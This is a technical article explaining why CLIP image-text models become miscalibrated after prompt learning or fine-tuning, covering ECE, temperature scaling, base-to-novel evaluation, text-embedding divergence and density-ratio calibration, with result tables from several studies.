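# Miscalibration of contrastive image-text models after fine-tuning and prompt learning

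## How CLIP produces a confidence, and how calibration is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI published in 2021, measures how well an image matches a piece of text. This lets it classify images into almost any set of categories. The user describes each category in words, and CLIP picks the one whose description fits the image best. It also gives a probability for that choice, which is its confidence. A hospital might accept a diagnosis made with 95% confidence and send one made with 55% to a doctor, but this only makes sense if the 95% diagnoses are right about 95 times in 100. Researchers call a model calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy in this way.

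CLIP is fairly well calibrated without further training, but many users train it on a modest number of labelled images for a particular task. This usually raises accuracy on the classes in training but widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap tends to be largest on classes and kinds of image that the further training left out. Much of this miscalibration arises because CLIP turns a small change in the geometry of its embeddings into a large change in probability.

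### From two encoders to a probability

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Both vectors are called embeddings. Pre-training works on batches of $N$ images with their captions. Its loss, in the form that *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) sets out, is

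$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\ell_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\ell_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_{ji}}}\right],$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The first term is small when the model finds the right caption for an image among all the captions in the batch, and the second when it finds the right image for a caption.

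Classification reuses the first half of this game. In place of captions the user supplies class names, each set in a hand-written prompt such as "a photo of a {class}". The text encoder produces one embedding per class, scaled to length one. CLIP then takes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. For an image $x$ and a class $c$ with prompt $t_c$, the probability is

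$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\tau\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_c))\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(\tau\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))\right)}.$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the image and text encoders, and the sum runs over all candidate classes. The products inside the exponentials are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The factor $\tau$ is the logit scale. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives its usual value as 100. Some papers call $\tau$ the temperature, but the temperature in temperature scaling divides the logits instead of multiplying them. Zero-shot CLIP is CLIP used this way, with a hand-written prompt and no training on the task.

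A scale of 100 makes the probabilities very sensitive. With two classes the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between the logits, a form that Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, use in a proof about confidence. If the better class leads by a cosine gap $g$, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100g}}.$$

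A gap of 0.01 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 0.02 gives 88%, and a gap of 0.03 gives 95%. Without the scale, a gap of 0.03 would give only 50.7%. If further training pushes the two text embeddings apart so that the typical gap grows from 0.01 to 0.03 without changing any prediction, confidence rises by 22 percentage points while accuracy stays the same.

The same embeddings can also produce quite different confidences depending on how many class names the user lists. If the top class leads each of 99 others by 0.03, its probability is only 17%, because the 99 small terms in the denominator add up. To reach 95%, it would need to lead each of them by about 0.075.

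### Calibration and its measures

The standard definitions come from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{y}=y \mid \hat{p}=p)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers can't check this directly because confidence is continuous and a finite test set has almost no predictions at exactly 0.8. Instead, they usually group predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it, and an underconfident one rises above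 it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the sizes back in and reduces the diagram to one figure:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. In an invented example with two occupied bins, 600 predictions have a mean confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 84%, and 400 have a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 63%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 6 and 3 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8%.

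Because the formula uses absolute values, ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. In the invented example, the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE counts both the same way. When direction matters, researchers also look at the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy and is positive for overconfidence. Over all 1,000 predictions in the example, it is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 points. Two models with the same ECE can need opposite corrections, which is why Wang and colleagues attach a sign to their class-by-class results. ECE also has to be read alongside accuracy, since a classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes and always reports 10% confidence gets a perfect score.

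### Temperature scaling

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were mostly overconfident, some of them badly. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling brought this down to 1.26%. The method divides every logit by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c=\frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k\exp(z_k/T)}.$$

One fits $T$ on labelled images not used in training, choosing the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum over images of $-\log p$ for the correct class. The network does not change. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities towards an even spread over the classes, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. For CLIP, dividing by $T$ is the same as replacing the logit scale of 100 with $100/T$. With $T=2$, the two-class gap of 0.03 gives a confidence of 82% instead of 95%.

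Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ cannot change the predicted class. If $z_a > z_b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$. The exponential function preserves that order, and the two probabilities share a denominator, so $p_a > p_b$. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the whole ranking of classes stays the same, and that the top confidence falls steadily as $T$ rises, unless all the logits are equal. So accuracy is unchanged, but because a single $T$ moves the confidence of all predictions in the same direction, it cannot correct overconfidence on some images and underconfidence on others at once.

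More flexible corrections exist, but they have often made calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear map of the logits, left the CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 25.49%, higher than with no correction. Its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of classes, and Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting on the small held-out set.

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the images the model will later classify, which matters a good deal for CLIP. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using ordinary image classifiers and ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 19 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths. For the classifier EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth strength and by 3.4 at the fifth,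 compared with no scaling. New classes also break the assumption, and a temperature fitted on the training classes often fails on them.

### Ways to adapt CLIP, and how to test them

Most adaptation methods freeze the encoders and train a small number of added parameters. CoOp (Context Optimization) replaces the hand-written words of the prompt with trainable vectors, often 16 of them, and keeps the class name at the end. It fits the vectors to the labelled images with cross-entropy loss. CoCoOp adds the output of a small network to these vectors. The network takes the image as input, so each image gets its own prompt. KgCoOp trains a prompt as CoOp does but penalises text embeddings that move away from those of the hand-written prompt. MaPLe puts trainable vectors into both the image and text encoders.

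Adapters work on the encoders' output. CLIP-Adapter, for example, trains a small network on top of the frozen image features and mixes the network's output with the original features. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of both encoders.

Many comparisons of these methods follow the base-to-novel protocol (called "base-to-new" in some papers). It uses 11 datasets: ImageNet and Caltech101 for everyday objects; OxfordPets, StanfordCars, Flowers102, Food101 and FGVCAircraft for similar classes of one kind of thing; SUN397 for scenes; UCF101 for human actions; DTD for textures; and EuroSAT for satellite images of land use. Researchers split the classes of each dataset in half. They train on the base classes, usually with 16 images per class, then test separately on fresh images of the base classes and on images of the novel classes, for which the model has only the names. The training sets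 are small. For EuroSAT, Wang and colleagues train on 80 images from the five base classes and test on 3,900 images from the five novel ones. For ImageNet, the corresponding numbers are 8,000 and 25,000. They average their results over three runs with ViT-B/16, a CLIP version whose image encoder cuts pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

Each half of the test uses only its own class names as candidates, which makes the task easier. Wang, Li and Wei report that zero-shot CLIP's accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets, is 69.5% on the base classes and 74.3% on the novel ones. Jiang and colleagues report 64.0% when all of a dataset's classes are candidates. Since a shorter list also raises confidence, calibration figures from the two setups are not strictly comparable.

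A second kind of test introduces covariate shift by keeping the classes the same and changing the images. The model is trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with 16 images each, and then is tested on four other datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original method. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers got them wrong.

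### How well calibrated is CLIP before any adaptation?

The claim that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated goes back to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021), which compared many image classifiers of the time. The newest models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, and zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. But the CLIP result came from testing only two CLIP models on ImageNet, which is limited evidence for a claim that later papers rely on heavily. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work finding that CLIP models are better calibrated than models trained on ImageNet, but not always well calibrated, and that their calibration seems to depend on the distribution and quantity of their training data.

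Later papers report broader results. The table gives the ECE, in percent, of zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16. The figures for base and novel classes come from Wang and colleagues, and those for all classes together come from Jiang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Base classes | Novel classes | All classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.51 | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| Caltech101 | 6.49 | 1.60 | 5.07 |
| OxfordPets | 2.25 | 3.42 | 4.45 |
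| StanfordCars | 3.74 | 3.31 | 4.45 |
| Flowers102 | 3.11 | 4.91 | 2.82 |
| Food101 | 1.57 | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| FGVCAircraft | 3.03 | 6.55 | 5.42 |
| SUN397 | 1.59 | 3.48 | 2.19 |
| DTD | 4.53 | 6.86 | 8.23 |
| EuroSAT | 8.35 | 9.12 | 7.22 |
| UCF101 | 3.24 | 5.52 | 3.06 |
| Average | 3.58 | 4.43 | 4.27 |

Wang, Li and Wei report the same 3.58% on base classes and 4.61% on novel ones. For comparison, ResNet-152, one of the ImageNet classifiers of 2017, had an ECE of 5.48% as trained and 1.86% after temperature scaling. Zero-shot CLIP's ECE on ImageNet is close to 1.86%, even though nobody fitted a temperature to ImageNet labels.

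The aircraft row shows that CLIP can be fairly well calibrated even when it is often wrong. Choosing among all the classes, it names the right aircraft in only 24% of cases, but its confidence is also low, and its ECE is 5.42%. The pre-training loss may be part of the reason. It is a log-likelihood, which in expectation is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. But pre-training calibrates a choice among captions in a batch, and that calibration is not guaranteed to carry over to a choice among class names in a template.

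CLIP's calibration carries over less well to EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. EuroSAT has the highest ECE on both the base and the novel classes in the base-to-novel test, and CLIP's accuracy over all ten classes is 42%. DTD, the texture dataset, has an even higher ECE than EuroSAT when CLIP chooses among all its classes. Caltech101 is a milder exception. CLIP is right 93% of the time on it, and Jiang and colleagues find that its accuracy exceeds its confidence in most bins, which means it is underconfident.

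Changing the images raises CLIP's zero-shot calibration error only moderately. Wang, Li and Wei measure an ECE of 2.44% on ImageNet-V2, 3.51% on ImageNet-R, 4.88% on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.34% on ImageNet-A, an average of 4.79%. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 4.97%, and their result for the hard photographs of ImageNet-A is nearly the same as Wang, Li and Wei's.

The measured calibration error depends somewhat on the metric. Adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin, barely changes the averages over the 11 datasets, giving 3.62% on base classes and 4.58% on novel classes. Wang, Li and Wei find higher errors, 6.35% and 6.55%, with a stricter metric that also groups images by how near they lie to other images before comparing confidence with accuracy. Evidently, some overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within the ordinary bins.

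Calibration also depends on the wording of the prompt. *A-TPT* (2025), a paper on tuning prompts at test time, compares 80 hand-written prompt styles and finds that prompts with similar accuracy can differ considerably in calibration. A zero-shot ECE therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a study that picks its template for accuracy may get a better or worse calibrated baseline by chance.

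Not every recent image model is well calibrated. In 2021, newer and more accurate classifiers were also better calibrated, but Hekler and colleagues found that this trend no longer holds. ConvNeXt reaches 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer reaches 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. The newer models tend to be underconfident. These are conventional classifiers, so the result doesn't contradict the figures for zero-shot CLIP, but it does mean that CLIP's being recent is no reason to assume it is well calibrated.

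Models more closely related to CLIP also differ in calibration. *Language as a Label* (2025) compares several image-text models on recognising everyday postures. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, which train with a softmax over competing texts as CLIP does, were better calibrated when the models shared a temperature than SigLIP, which scores every image-text pair independently. SigLIP's scores over a fixed list of classes are flatter, with smaller margins between the first and second choice. This is a single study of a narrow task, but the difference is what one would expect from the two training losses.

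## CoOp on classes it was not trained on

CoOp learns its context vectors from images of the base classes. Any class name can follow these vectors, so the learned prompt can also classify images of novel classes, which were absent from training. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained CLIP with CoOp and six related methods on the base classes of the 11 datasets, then measured calibration on the novel classes. CoOp's ECE averaged 13.84%, about three times the 4.43% of zero-shot CLIP.

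### Seven methods on eleven datasets

The other six methods were CoCoOp, KgCoOp, MaPLe, ProDA, ProGrad and PromptSRC. ProDA learns a distribution over prompts instead of a single prompt. ProGrad favours training updates that agree with zero-shot CLIP. PromptSRC trains vectors in both encoders and uses zero-shot CLIP as a teacher. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets, in percent.

| Method | ECE, base | ECE, novel | Accuracy, novel | Mean confidence, novel |
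|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 | 74.3 | 72 |
| CoOp | 2.95 | 13.84 | 63.2 | 77 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 | 6.29 | 72.3 | 77 |
| MaPLe | 2.76 | 5.77 | 74.4 | 78 |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 | 4.36 | 72.5 | 74 |
| ProDA | 5.11 | 4.27 | 73.7 | 75 |
| ProGrad | 5.76 | 4.22 | 70.5 | 73 |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 | 3.84 | 75.6 | 77 |

CoOp is poorly calibrated only on the novel classes, and on the base classes it is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones, but CoOp is overconfident on both, with a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 83% on the base classes. The other six methods are underconfident on the base classes. CoOp's adaptive calibration error on the novel classes is also high, at 13.76%, so the binning doesn't explain its high error there.

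CoOp's novel-class ECE varies widely across datasets. It is 28.44% on FGVCAircraft and 26.86% on DTD, but only 1.83% on OxfordPets, where it is lower than zero-shot CLIP's. FGVCAircraft is hard for the better methods too, with PromptSRC reaching an ECE of 9.79%.

On DTD, CoOp is overconfident in every bin that holds any predictions. The gap is largest in the bin that ends at 90% confidence, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 41.6 points, so fewer than half of those predictions are right. Someone who checked by hand only the predictions below 80% confidence would miss every error in that bin. In the top bin, the gap is still 18.6 points. MaPLe has a gap of 38.1 points in one bin, while ProGrad's largest gap is 8.1 points.

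More training images don't remove the miscalibration. Wang and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 16 per class on UCF101 and DTD and found miscalibration throughout. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, tried 4 to 32 images per class with CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe. With more images, base-class ECE fell but novel-class ECE rose. This makes sense if the miscalibration on novel classes comes from fitting the base classes too closely.

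The problem also occurs across image encoders. On Flowers102, Wang and colleagues measured CoOp's novel-class ECE at 15.72% with ResNet-50, 21.07% with ViT-B/32 and 18.34% with ViT-B/16. Ahamed and colleagues reported averages of 9.38%, 10.13% and 12.63% for the same three encoders over ten datasets, excluding ImageNet. They also trained CoOp on SigLIP, which raised novel-class ECE from 3.22% to 6.94%. SigLIP lost about as much novel-class accuracy as CLIP did (5.5 points against 5.7), but its ECE rose by less than half as much.

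Full fine-tuning can cause similar miscalibration. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, FLYP, and its novel-class ECE averaged 13.27%. Its ECE was much lower than CoOp's on DTD, at 12.30%, but much higher on SUN397, at 21.72% against CoOp's 13.70%. Freezing the encoders therefore does not cause the overconfidence, although it makes CoOp's overconfidence easier to analyse.

### How training spreads the text embeddings

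Because CoOp leaves the image encoder frozen, only the text embeddings can move. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Write $v$ for the image embedding and $w_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$. Ignoring the rescaling to length one, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c}=\tau\,\bigl(p_c-\mathbf{1}[c=y]\bigr)\,v.$$

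The bracket is negative for the correct class and positive for the others. If the text embeddings were free to move, a training step would push the correct one towards the image and the wrong ones away from it, with the strongest push on wrong classes with high probability. The loss keeps falling after the model classifies every training image correctly, because a larger lead for the correct class still raises $p_y$.

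CoOp's text embeddings all depend on the same context vectors, so changing those vectors to fit the base classes also shifts the embedding of every novel class.

Wang, Li and Wei build their 2025 explanation on this. Because the images stay put, they argue, pushing wrong texts away from images amounts to pushing the texts away from one another, novel classes included. They measure the effect by text divergence, which they call the feature divergence score. For a set of $N$ text embeddings $z_i$ it is

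$$\text{FD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{z_j\in\mathcal{N}_M(z_i)}\text{dist}(z_i,z_j),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_M(z_i)$ holds the $M$ nearest neighbours of $z_i$. A high score means that even the closest class names lie far apart.

On UCF101, CoOp raised the text divergence of both base and novel classes well above that of zero-shot CLIP. On DTD, the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others grew for both groups. Other methods, including CoCoOp and MaPLe, showed the same pattern. Wang, Li and Wei also found that strengthening KgCoOp's penalty for moving text embeddings brought text divergence back towards the zero-shot level. Confidence also stayed near that level, which leaves KgCoOp underconfident on the base classes.

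They add a small proof that links spread to confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and their logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The higher probability is then the sigmoid of the absolute difference between the logits, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\max}]=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sqrt{2}\,\sigma u}}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-u^2/2}\,du.$$

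The fraction grows with $\sigma$ for every positive $u$, so the integral grows too. Increasing $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 raises the expected confidence from about 72.5% to 82.8%. The mean of the logits has no effect, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged.

The proof is sound but covers only the last step of the argument, because it starts from the spread of the logits rather than the spread of the text embeddings. Two text embeddings could move apart in a direction orthogonal to every image embedding without changing any logit. The measurements on DTD suggest that this doesn't happen in practice, but they cover only one dataset. The proof also considers only two independent logits, which are only a rough approximation of the logits for fifty related aircraft classes.

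The 2024 study had found a related pattern using a different measure, the distance from each novel class's text embedding to its nearest base classes. On StanfordCars, novel classes farther from the base classes had higher confidence and more overconfidence, which led Wang and colleagues to develop distance-aware calibration. Distance from the base classes and distance among all class names can increase together.

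The explanation from Wang, Li and Wei also depends on accuracy. CoOp raises confidence on both base and novel classes. On base classes accuracy rises too, so CoOp stays calibrated. On novel classes, they write, accuracy is "nearly unchanged", so CoOp becomes overconfident.

### Lost accuracy and added confidence

That last step doesn't fit the paper's own results. CoOp's accuracy on novel classes averages 61.74%, against 74.32% for zero-shot CLIP, and a model that loses 12.6 points of accuracy becomes overconfident even if its confidence doesn't change.

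CoOp's ECE limits how much its confidence can have risen. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, which averages the absolute gaps of the bins so that they don't cancel. Wang, Li and Wei report an ECE of 14.58% for CoOp on novel classes. Its accuracy on them was 61.74%, so its mean confidence was at most 61.74 + 14.58 = 76.3%.

The appendix of the 2024 study contains the measured confidences, for a separate set of runs. All figures are for novel classes, in percent.

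| Dataset | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, CoOp | Confidence, zero-shot | Confidence, CoOp | ECE, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 35.9 | 22.9 | 41 | 51 | 28.44 |
| DTD | 60.6 | 44.4 | 52 | 71 | 26.86 |
| UCF101 | 78.6 | 57.3 | 73 | 77 | 19.24 |
| Flowers102 | 77.5 | 57.1 | 79 | 75 | 18.34 |
| SUN397 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 72 | 78 | 13.70 |
| EuroSAT | 63.8 | 65.3 | 62 | 75 | 12.71 |
| StanfordCars | 75.0 | 58.5 | 72 | 71 | 12.50 |
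| ImageNet | 68.1 | 59.1 | 68 | 70 | 10.69 |
| Caltech101 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 95 | 95 | 4.08 |
| Food101 | 91.1 | 84.3 | 89 | 88 | 3.83 |
| OxfordPets | 97.1 | 91.3 | 94 | 92 | 1.83 |
| Average | 74.3 | 63.2 | 72 | 77 | 13.84 |

On average, zero-shot CLIP's confidence is about 2 points below its accuracy, while CoOp's is about 14 points above. Of that 16-point difference, 11 points come from CoOp's lower accuracy and 5 from its higher confidence.

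CoOp and PromptSRC both have a mean confidence of 77% on novel classes, but PromptSRC is right 75.6% of the time and CoOp 63.2%. Of the seven methods, PromptSRC has the lowest ECE and CoOp has the highest.

The source of CoOp's overconfidence differs considerably between datasets. On Flowers102 and StanfordCars, confidence fell slightly, and the overconfidence comes entirely from a much larger fall in accuracy. On UCF101, where Wang, Li and Wei measured text divergence, accuracy fell by 21 points and confidence rose by only 4. Among the datasets with large errors, DTD best supports their explanation, since confidence there rose by 19 points. On EuroSAT, accuracy improved a little, so all of the overconfidence comes from increased confidence.

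Wang and colleagues asked in 2024 whether falling accuracy explained the miscalibration. They argued that tuned models are still more confident than zero-shot CLIP, citing MaPLe, which has almost exactly the zero-shot accuracy on novel classes but a mean confidence of 78%. MaPLe is a fair example of added confidence, but it raised ECE from 4.43% to 5.77%, which does little to explain CoOp's much larger error.

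How much of the change in calibration error comes from lost accuracy and how much from added confidence also depends on how CoOp is trained. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the 2024 study, and they report a novel-class accuracy of 68.32% and an ECE of 12.45%. CoOp lost only 6 points of accuracy, yet its calibration error was nearly as large as in the 2024 study. If almost all of that error is overconfidence, as it was in 2024, mean confidence was close to 81%, and added confidence explains more than half of the change.

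There is better evidence for added confidence outside the 11 datasets. When Wang, Li and Wei tested CoOp under covariate shift, its average accuracy over the four shifted datasets was 57.7%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 57.2%, but its average ECE was 7.18%, compared with 4.79% for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-A, both had an accuracy of 47.81%, but ECE was 15.34% for CoOp and 8.34% for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-R, ECE fell from 3.51% to 0.80% with almost no change in accuracy, as one would expect from added confidence if zero-shot CLIP had been underconfident there.

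Their most extreme result comes from pathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colon tissue. CoOp reached 92.5% accuracy on the base classes with an ECE of only 1.56%, so testing on those classes alone would not have revealed a problem. On the novel classes, its accuracy was 31.6% and its ECE 61.28%, compared with 44.7% and 15.27% for zero-shot CLIP. The 13-point drop in accuracy can't explain the 46-point rise in ECE. CoOp's mean confidence on the novel classes must have been around 90%, unless a good part of its calibration error was underconfidence, which is hard to believe at that accuracy.

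Text divergence may still be a cause, even on Flowers102. CoOp's accuracy fell by 20 points there and its confidence by only 4, whereas a calibrated model's confidence would also have fallen by 20. Wider spacing between the text embeddings may have kept the confidence from falling further. Separating the changes in accuracy and confidence can't show what the confidence would have been without the extra spacing.

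Ahamed and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They added a term to MaPLe's training loss that pushes the text embeddings of neighbouring base classes apart. Averaged over ten datasets, novel-class ECE rose from 6.18% to 6.80%, as the text-divergence account predicts, but accuracy also fell from 75.64% to 72.06%. The fall in accuracy is more than enough to explain the rise in ECE. The extra spread therefore harmed performance on novel classes, but the results don't clearly show that it did so by making the model more confident.

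They attribute the miscalibration to what they call semantic drift, the angle between a class's learned text embedding and its zero-shot one. Context vectors fitted to the base classes move the novel classes' text embeddings away from positions that pre-training had matched to images. They also believe that prompt learning draws the base classes' embeddings together, but Wang, Li and Wei measured the opposite on UCF101.

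The evidence for drift is stronger. When Ahamed and colleagues penalised only that angle, MaPLe's novel-class ECE fell from 6.18% to 4.28%, while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 75.36%. Drift could plausibly reduce accuracy as well, since a misplaced text embedding will match the wrong images. But MaPLe's novel-class accuracy was already slightly above zero-shot CLIP's before they added the penalty, so this experiment can't show whether drift causes CoOp's 11-point loss of accuracy.

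## Why a temperature fitted on the training classes fails on new ones

Temperature scaling needs labelled images, and someone who tunes CLIP on the base classes usually has labels only for those. The temperature is therefore fitted on base-class images, even though the worst overconfidence appears on novel classes. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the same seven prompt-learning methods. They fitted the temperature on four labelled images set aside per base class, or 50 per class for ImageNet.

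For ProDA on ImageNet, a temperature fitted on the base classes cut base-class ECE from 4.82% to 1.94% but raised novel-class ECE from 1.59% to 3.90%. Fitting the temperature this way also raised average novel-class ECE across the 11 datasets for six of the seven methods, including KgCoOp (from 4.36% to 8.49%) and ProGrad (from 4.22% to 10.25%). All six are underconfident on the base classes, so their fitted temperatures tend to fall below 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens every prediction, including novel-class predictions that were already too confident.

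CoOp is the exception. It is overconfident by about 2 points on the base classes and 14 on the novel ones, so a temperature that corrects the first gap barely reduces the second. Average novel-class ECE fell only from 13.84% to 12.95%, and the change varied widely by dataset. On DTD the error fell from 26.86% to 10.67%, but on Flowers102 it rose from 18.34% to 25.16%. CoOp was already overconfident on the novel flowers, so the rise in error means the temperature fitted for that dataset was almost certainly below 1.

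Wang and colleagues also fitted CoOp's temperature on labelled images of the novel classes, which a user would not normally have. Novel-class ECE fell to 7.56%, but base-class ECE rose from 2.95% to 13.05%. If nearly all of this base-class error is underconfidence, mean confidence on the base classes dropped from 85% to about 70%, while accuracy stayed at 83%.

Some of the increase in calibration error is unrelated to new classes. On Food101, the base-fitted temperature raised ECE on the base classes too, for all seven methods and for zero-shot CLIP, whose ECE went from 1.57% to 8.29%. Food101's 204 calibration images evidently don't represent the test images well, and EuroSAT has only 20 calibration images. On ImageNet, which has 25,000, novel-class ECE rose by 0.4 to 2.3 points for the six methods, compared with 0.9 to 6.0 points on average over all the datasets. But most of these methods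 are also less underconfident on ImageNet's base classes, which leaves the temperature less to correct, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the larger calibration set.

Sharifdeen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2026. Novel-class ECE was higher with temperature scaling than without it for MaPLe (7.28% vs. 5.76%) and KgCoOp (5.18% vs. 3.71%), but lower for CoOp (9.45% vs. 12.45%). The methods' accuracies also differ with and without scaling, by 1.4 points for CoOp. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the figures must come from different trained models, which may also explain some of the differences in ECE.

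### Same confidence, different accuracy

Suppose a model chooses between two classes and assigns 80% confidence to its predictions on both base and novel classes. It is right 88% of the time on the base classes and 70% on the novel ones. A temperature of 0.70 raises confidence to 88% on both, which corrects the base classes but increases overconfidence on the novel ones from 10 points to 18. A temperature of 1.64 corrects the novel classes but leaves the base classes 18 points underconfident.

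A more flexible curve would not help. Both groups start at 80% confidence, so any correction based only on confidence must give them the same corrected value.

Binning methods share this problem and are also harder to apply to new classes. Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there on held-out images. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead, and multi-isotonic regression extends this to many classes. Some of these methods work very well on the base classes of ImageNet, where multi-isotonic regression reduced ProDA's ECE to 0.82%. But Wang and colleagues give no results for novel classes, because these methods take the base-class probabilities as input. A correction fitted separately for each class can't be fitted for a class without labelled images. A single curve fitted to the top confidence could be applied to any list of labels,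 but it would carry over the base classes' relation between confidence and accuracy, as a temperature does.

A correction for novel classes therefore needs some second quantity that differs between predictions with the same confidence.

### Distance between images

Density-ratio calibration uses the distance from an image to other images. It comes from Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, who examined 504 ImageNet classifiers. Most were more overconfident on images unlike the rest of the data than on typical images with the same confidence, and temperature scaling did little about it. They measure an image's proximity as

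$$D(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i\in\mathcal{N}_K(x)}\text{dist}(x,x_i)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_K(x)$ holds the $K=10$ nearest held-out images and the distances are between image features. An image in a crowded region scores close to 1, and an isolated one close to 0.

To correct the confidence, they split the held-out images into correctly and wrongly classified ones. For each group they estimate how densely its images fill the plane of confidence and proximity. With $f_+$ for the density of correct predictions, $f_-$ for that of wrong ones, and $r$ for the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of correct ones, Bayes' rule gives

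$$P(\text{correct}\mid \hat{p},D)=\frac{f_+(\hat{p},D)}{f_+(\hat{p},D)+r\,f_-(\hat{p},D)}.$$

On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs with many rare species, this method cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 4.85% to 0.78%. Xiong and colleagues restrict the method to a fixed set of classes, and the formula shows one reason, since $r$ depends on the model's accuracy. CoOp's accuracy is 83% on the base classes, which makes $r$ about 0.2, but 63% on the novel classes, which would make $r$ about 0.58. For a prediction where $f_-$ is twice $f_+$, the base-class ratio gives a confidence of 71%, and the novel-class ratio gives 46%.

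Wang and colleagues' results support this. The table gives the average ECE on novel classes, in percent, over the 11 datasets. Both corrections use only base-class images.

| Method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Density-ratio calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 4.43 | 5.20 | 5.01 |
| CoOp | 13.84 | 12.95 | 15.23 |
| CoCoOp | 6.29 | 9.18 | 8.40 |
| MaPLe | 5.77 | 6.68 | 8.89 |
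| KgCoOp | 4.36 | 8.49 | 8.97 |
| ProDA | 4.27 | 7.70 | 7.99 |
| ProGrad | 4.22 | 10.25 | 14.53 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 | 6.77 | 8.40 |

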